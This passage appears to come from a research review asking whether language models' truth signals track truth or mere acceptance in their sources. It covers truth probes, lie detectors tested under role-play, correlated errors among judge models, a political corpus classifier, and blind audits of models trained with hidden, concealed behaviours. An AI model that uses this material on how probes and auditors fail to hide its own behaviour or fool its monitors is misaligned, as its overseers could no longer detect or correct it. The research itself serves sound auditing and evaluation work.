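The average scores are better evidence than this angle. Both probes used logistic regression, and Marks and Tegmark showed that this method can find a direction tilted away from the one a model uses for a property when the model represents other properties along overlapping directions. The second probe may also have detected old-fashioned subject matter, such as ether and phlogiston, rather than endorsement.

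The result counts against the version of the accepted-belief hypothesis in which any claim that was once widely believed gets a higher score. It doesn't count against the version in which the score depends on acceptance by recent sources. "False" in this study means false by modern consensus, and the prompt for writing the statements excluded anything still debatable. Llama's training data includes refutations of the ether as well as the old arguments for it, so both hypotheses predict a low score, as in the second row of the table. A truth probe fitted to a model trained only on old texts would be a better test, because we now know which beliefs shared by those texts were wrong.

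Besides their caution about likelihood, Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may track coherence. They also note that era-believed statements are plausible falsehoods, while the falsehoods in the probe's training data were obvious. They have some evidence that the probe's score matters for behaviour. When they challenged the fine-tuned personas, the model stood by about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one above. The correlation was weak (0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

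### Claims that a model knows nothing about

A true-or-false probe classifies every statement as true or false, even one that the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A researcher can check a map and label the statement false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for either answer. A probe trained on such labels may pick up patterns in the researcher's labelling instead of anything the model has learned.

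They therefore define three cases. A statement is true for a model if what the model learned in training gives the statement a probability above some threshold, false if its negation passes a threshold, and neither if both fall short. To create statements that are neither true nor false for a model, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

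Standard probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even after the researchers added a way to express uncertainty. A new probe with three categories did better and transferred better to other topics. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so a low score for truth does not necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false.

The third category is less useful for studying framing because it doesn't separate disputed claims from unknown ones. If the threshold is 0.8 and a model's sources are evenly split on a claim, neither the claim nor its negation passes. The claim then gets the same label as one about Staakess, even if there is a large literature on both sides. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims as one type of "neither" but tested only invented names. Their definition also refers to what a model has learned,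 so a probe that met it perfectly would reflect the balance of the model's sources.

### Lie detectors under role-play

Developers would most need a truth probe when a model is saying something false. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested probes in that situation in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B and two Google models. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who deny established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

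On Llama, most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the character's instructions appeared only before the false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. When the researchers put the same instructions before the true answers too, several probes did much worse. One that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A probe trained on plain statements like Marks and Tegmark's scored about 0.6 in both setups, though a version adapted to conversations stayed near 0.9.

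Even the adapted version failed another test. The researchers asked questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but ignores the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The adapted version's AUROC was 0.105, so it nearly always rated the wrong answer as truer. All the other earlier probes also scored below chance, except one that gave inverted results elsewhere. In the probes' training data, true answers had usually followed instructions too.

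Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly. This probe scored 0.976 on the characters' answers and 1.000 on the test with brackets. They had designed the training data to remove this confusion, so the perfect score is unsurprising, but the result for the characters is a real improvement. Other confusions probably remain, since on one of the Google models, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for known confusions almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the characters' answers.

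These tests can't separate truth from accepted belief either. The researchers kept only questions that the helpful assistant answered correctly, and they defined a lie as an answer that contradicts the assistant's usual view. Their probe can still detect that view while the model plays another character.

### Known facts, shared errors and value judgements

A carefully trained probe could help catch a model that contradicts what it has learned about facts that are now well established. But later training can move the signal that the probe reads. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice. The signal for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators then moved 28% of the way from the average for falsehoods to the average for truths, even though none of the training examples were about history.

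A truth probe also misses much of framing because it scores one statement at a time. A history of radio can leave out Popov and still consist entirely of true statements about Marconi.

The evidence favours the accepted-belief hypothesis for facts that most sources get wrong, although none of these studies tested a large model on a widespread error from its original corpus. Frequency is enough to create a truth signal in a small network, and false documents can shift the signal in a large one. Krestnikov's small models also mostly failed to filter out errors that followed a consistent rule.

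The inverse cube law example suggests that a probe could give a low score to an isolated error that conflicts with much of what a model has learned, even if many documents repeat the error. A probe is less likely to give a low score to an error that a whole field has built into its other claims. In 1930, for example, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, although evidence from matching fossils and coastlines had already been published. To go beyond those sources, a model's signal would have to give the evidence more weight than the experts' conclusion. A model might reach the right answer by reasoning at length, but a probe usually reads the activations for a bare statement, before the model has done any such reasoning.

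Value judgements lack the agreed labels that a probe needs for training. Sturgeon and colleagues' tests of the model trained on bad medical advice included pairs of moral statements. Another language model wrote these pairs, following instructions that defined the "true" statement in each as the correct, morally aligned or "good" stance. In one pair, the first statement calls helping a stranger a moral obligation and the second calls it a foolish risk. A high probe score for the first shows that the tested model represents it somewhat like an established fact. This could be because most writers agree with the statement, because post-training rewarded it, or because it is true, if there are moral truths.

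Researchers could instead label statements by the answers of a named group, such as the respondents to a national survey, and report the result as agreement with that group. Or they could train a probe on moral questions that nearly everyone answers alike, such as whether it is wrong to torture animals for fun, and apply it to disputed ones. Christiano and colleagues showed that this strategy can fail, because a probe that tracks majority opinion would do equally well on the easy cases. Later experiments settled the question of the ether, but in a moral dispute there may be no later observation that both sides would accept as showing whether the probe tracks truth or majority opinion.

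## Testing detection methods that come from the same data

Most of the tools researchers use to find framings are themselves language models. Ceron and colleagues had two models classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Waight and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which answers favoured the Chinese government, and Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude describe the features they found in Qwen and Llama. These tools were probably trained on much of the same web text as the models they assessed, and on much of the web text in the corpora they assessed.

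Some framings are hard to detect when the judge model was trained on the same data as the model it tests. If most English sources call the events of 1857 in India a mutiny, a judge trained on them might treat "mutiny" as the ordinary name and mark "uprising" as slanted. A second judge trained on similar data would probably agree, which would look like independent confirmation.

### Epistemic circularity

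Philosophers call an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gives the example of checking someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Looking out of the window relies on eyesight again, and so does using a camera, because someone has to look at the photographs. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source, and suggests that perception, memory and reasoning are basic.

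Alston argues that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a tree is enough to justify believing that there is a tree, unless there is evidence against it. A person can then collect many accurate perceptions and infer that perception is reliable, without having established this first. But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who doubts that perception is reliable, since they have no reason to accept the premises. And anyone who insists on an argument for every premise will eventually have to assume the conclusion.

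Alston's defence of basic sources remains disputed. In *Circularity and Stability*, Lammenranta argues that Alston fails in his later attempt to evaluate these sources by their practical rationality without presupposing that they are reliable.

The reliability of judge models is what is in doubt, so a circular argument for it would be little help even if Alston is right. But a language model is not a basic source in Alston's sense, because people can read a document, wait for an event or check a proof without asking a model. Similarly, someone who distrusts their eyesight in dim light can touch the object, and whatever is wrong with their eyes need not affect their sense of touch. Such a check is more useful when the two methods fail in different ways.

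### What ten judges are worth

Suppose n judges score the same article. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors then has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × ((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

The average of ten independent judges' scores has a variance of 0.10σ², where σ² is the variance of a single judge's score. If every pair of judges has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.55σ², about the same as for 1.8 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot bring the variance below 0.5σ².

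Averaging judges' scores doesn't reduce a constant bias that they all share. If every judge scores every article five points too far to the right, so does their average, however many judges there are. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) likewise notes that averaging across a committee doesn't reduce the error that all its members share. A constant bias doesn't show up in the correlation between judges' errors either, because correlation measures only how errors vary around their own averages, so judges with uncorrelated errors can still share a bias.

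Researchers also cannot find a shared error by studying the scores more closely, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose the true quality of each answer is h higher than assumed, where h can be negative and can differ between answers. If every judge's error on that answer changes by −h, the scores and the disagreements between judges stay the same. The scores are therefore equally consistent with the judges being right and with all of them overrating one-sided answers. Distinguishing these cases requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

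Shared errors also become more harmful when developers train or select for high scores. A system that generates many answers and keeps the one with the best average score will tend to pick answers that all the judges overrate.

### How correlated the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. But some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and may mislead people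 too.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judge models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and their verdicts were compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

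Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Having the judges reason step by step raised the overall average to 0.46.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

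p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For example, two models that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 4% of them if their errors are independent and 12% if the correlation is 0.5.

The researchers tested 15 open models from five families, using the models' written answers and truth probes on their activations. False agreement occurred on 13.3% of false claims for the written answers and 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers (0.28, compared with 0.25), so reading activations doesn't avoid shared errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

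None of these studies varied the training text, so they don't show that overlapping corpora cause the correlations. They also used questions with accepted answers, and errors in judging framing could be more or less correlated than errors on those questions. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat agreement among several models as independent confirmation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that their eight models are not independent because they share training data. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), the scores of twelve judge models had an average correlation of 0.61, and the paper treats such agreement as a sign of consistency, not correctness.

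### The classifier behind the left–right figures

Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six of their datasets. Two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, labelled the documents. The researchers counted a document as political if either model assigned it to a side, and used Gemma's label if the models chose opposite sides. They tested this classifier on 2,923 American news articles with human labels and on a smaller set of documents from Dolma, an open training corpus. The table shows the share of each group that the classifier labelled correctly.

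| Classifier and test set | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone, news | 51% | 90% | 73% |
| Gemma alone, news | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Both models, news | 59% | 86% | 75% |
| Both models, Dolma documents | 81% | Not tested | 89% |

Each model alone missed about half of the left-leaning news articles. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have missed about a quarter, but it missed 41%. The formula for false agreement implies a correlation of about 0.66 between their misses, ignoring any articles that one model called left-leaning and the other right-leaning. The two models, one Chinese and one American, therefore missed largely the same articles. We would expect this if both had learned to treat a left-leaning framing as neutral. But the left-leaning articles may also have been milder than the right-leaning ones, and so harder for anyone to recognise.

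The classifier's instructions also contain contestable judgements. They list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States.

The classifier's error rates on news do not apply to the web as a whole. In the news test, it gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. If 95% of the documents in Dolma 3 are neutral, then at the same error rate it would wrongly flag about 13% of the corpus. It flagged only 6% in total, including any documents that really are political. Presumably a recipe or a product page is easier to recognise as neutral than a news report about Congress.

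The true error rate on neutral web pages is therefore lower than 14%, but nobody has measured it, and even a low rate could matter. The classifier labelled 3.84% of Dolma 3 as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. If neutral pages wrongly labelled as left-leaning made up 1.67% of the corpus, and no neutral pages were labelled as right-leaning, the correctly flagged documents would be evenly split between left and right. Correcting only for missed documents, using the miss rates from the news test, would instead raise the ratio of left to right from 1.77 to about 2.25.

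The test on Dolma documents doesn't settle this, because it used 81 left-leaning documents, 64 right-leaning ones and no neutral ones. Ceron and colleagues left out neutral documents because a text that takes no position on their eight policy issues could still be ideological in some other way. The two annotators were a master's student and one of the paper's authors.

The researchers also compared news outlets and found that articles from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Dolma 3, and those from right-leaning outlets 0.20%. They describe this check as independent of the classifier, but they counted only documents that the classifier had already flagged as political. The left-leaning skew is still plausible, since it appears in every dataset and the known errors on news would tend to hide it, but its size is much less certain. People with different politics could label a random sample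 of the flagged documents to estimate how many flags are wrong.

### Human readers, and which humans

Human readers can expose errors that judge models share. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared the scores that human experts and five judge models gave to 302 answers. Two of the judges scored only about 200 of the answers, because the study didn't let a model judge answers from its own developer's models. Four of the five judges were more lenient than the experts. A panel of those four would also have been too lenient, and no one could have detected this from its scores alone.

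People's errors also seem less similar than models' errors. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the panel of models. But this study defined the correct answer as the one most annotators chose, so if most of them made the same mistake, it would count as correct and anyone who avoided it would count as wrong.

It also matters who the people are, because an annotator who reads the same newspapers a model was trained on may miss the same framings as the model. Ceron and colleagues used news articles labeled by two experts, whom the dataset's creators had hired on the freelancing platform Upwork, and an undergraduate resolved the experts' disagreements. The norms for the Primals Inventory have a similar limit, since they come mostly from American and English-speaking volunteers.

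Researchers could recruit annotators from opposing sides of a dispute and publish each group's labels separately. A "neutral" label would then mean that neither group noticed a slant. This wouldn't prove that the text has no slant, but readers would know whose judgement the label reflects.

A single human reference can also mislead in the opposite direction. If an expert rates one answer too low, every judge that rated it correctly will appear to have overrated it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two references with unrelated errors solve this. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

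### Planted leanings and blind audits

Researchers can test detection methods by training a model to have a particular preference and giving it to auditors who don't know what the preference is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can check the auditors' findings without having to agree on what is neutral. In an early blind test of this kind, three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

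Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this into a benchmark, *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws came up. For each behaviour, they trained one model on example conversations and another on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained two versions of each model to conceal its behaviour, using a different method for each version, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

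The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the models. This rose most, to 58.0%, when it also had a tool that used another model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read activations usually helped less, but they sometimes made a large difference. For example, the agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a dictionary of the model's internal features.

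These figures reflect lenient scoring, since one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the auditor's final report must name the specific preference, such as one for owls, and not just conclude that the model seems biased. But the auditor still knows in advance to look for a preference.

The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, its success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to 22.2% for the hardest. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely with three harmless quirks, one of them a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that the quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers. How easily researchers could find the quirk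 from the activations still varied widely between methods. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's ordinary preference training, and generally much harder to find in student models trained on another model's answers.

This is a problem for anyone who plants leanings in a model to test a method for finding natural ones. Christian and colleagues' planted preference for authority came from a few answers repeated many times, whereas a framing from pretraining may come from millions of documents that never state it. Results from the more realistic methods in Szablewski and colleagues' study suggest that such framings are harder to find than most planted ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with naturally occurring ones.

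Sometimes even the known answer is doubtful. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3 14B did. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys the open models that researchers have used to test lie detectors and finds none with good enough evidence that the model holds its supposed hidden belief.

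Blind audits also compare a model with the version that existed before researchers planted a preference in it. They can show that a tool detects an added preference for Russia's interests, but not whether it would detect a framing that was already in the original Llama and that the auditor and the researchers took for granted.

### Changed corpora and later events

Experiments that change the training text avoid part of this difficulty. If a judge scores every answer five points too favourably towards a government, the difference between two models' scores is still correct, because both are off by the same amount. The bias doesn't cancel if the judge also responds to something else that differs between the models, such as a newspaper-like style. Liu's experiment on Chinese books needed no judge, because it measured how well each model predicted the same dated histories.

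Changing the training corpus can show how a set of documents affected a model, but not whether the documents were fair or accurate. It might also produce judge models that make different errors. A vintage judge like the one Levine and colleagues hope to use for talkie would judge by the assumptions of 1930 instead of today's.

Researchers can check a model's view of the facts against events after its cutoff, which no document in the corpus could have reported. They could ask a vintage model whether continents move, or record a current model's forecasts and wait. If the model merely repeats a consensus that turns out to be wrong, the outcome will show it. The check requires a corpus free of later text, which builders of vintage models have found hard to achieve. It also works best for outcomes that people can record without much interpretation, such as an election result. The reason a party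 lost is usually less suitable, because accounts of it will have their own framings.

### Formal proof

In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a program verifies every step by fixed rules, so the check doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the sources. The program wasn't trained on text, so it can't have picked up a framing from it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is a much smaller task than judging the whole argument.

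*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes how an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time. Many published results assumed it, so the model's training text probably contained far more papers that relied on it than argued against it. A signal that tracked acceptance would have favoured the hypothesis, but the model reached the opposite conclusion. The proof was checked in Lean, so people could accept the result without trusting the model.

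This shows that a model trained on human text can correct a widely held assumption in that text, at least when its answer can be checked. A model can search for a proof by trying many approaches and discarding those that fail, but no comparable test exists for an account of the causes of the 1857 rebellion.

### What could check a value judgement

Checking consistency is the nearest equivalent for values, because it can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, so the rate at which this happens is the minimum rate at which they agree on something false.

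The method misses consistent errors. If a model wrongly accepts that 61 is the larger of two numbers and rejects that it is the smaller, its answers don't contradict each other. Of the false claims that two models both accepted, the method caught 30% to 78% for written answers and 5% to 77% for probes. It caught the smallest share when the researchers had trained the probes on both claims of each pair, since those probes rarely gave contradictory results.

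A similar test for values would change the people in a case and keep everything else the same. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump but not against Xi Jinping, and we can notice this difference whatever we think of either leader. But somebody has to decide whether the cases are alike, and a developer could reply that a flyer against Xi puts the user at greater risk of arrest. A model that refused to criticise any leader would also pass the test, although deference to governments is itself a value judgement.

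Testers could also ask the people whom a text describes. If a model summarises the arguments over migration, supporters and opponents of tighter limits could each say whether the summary states their case as they would. They wouldn't have to agree about migration, and they could expose a distortion that neither the model nor its judges had detected. The test would check whether the model represents each view fairly, but not which view is right. Testers would also have to choose which groups to ask, and migrants themselves might not belong to either group.

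Mathematicians accept the result when Lean checks a proof because they agreed on the rules of proof beforehand. People who disagree about values could likewise agree in advance which cases count as alike, who will judge them and what result would show a slant. This would probably be easier for narrow questions, such as whether a model treats two parties' candidates equally, than for broad ones, such as whether its picture of human nature is too bleak.
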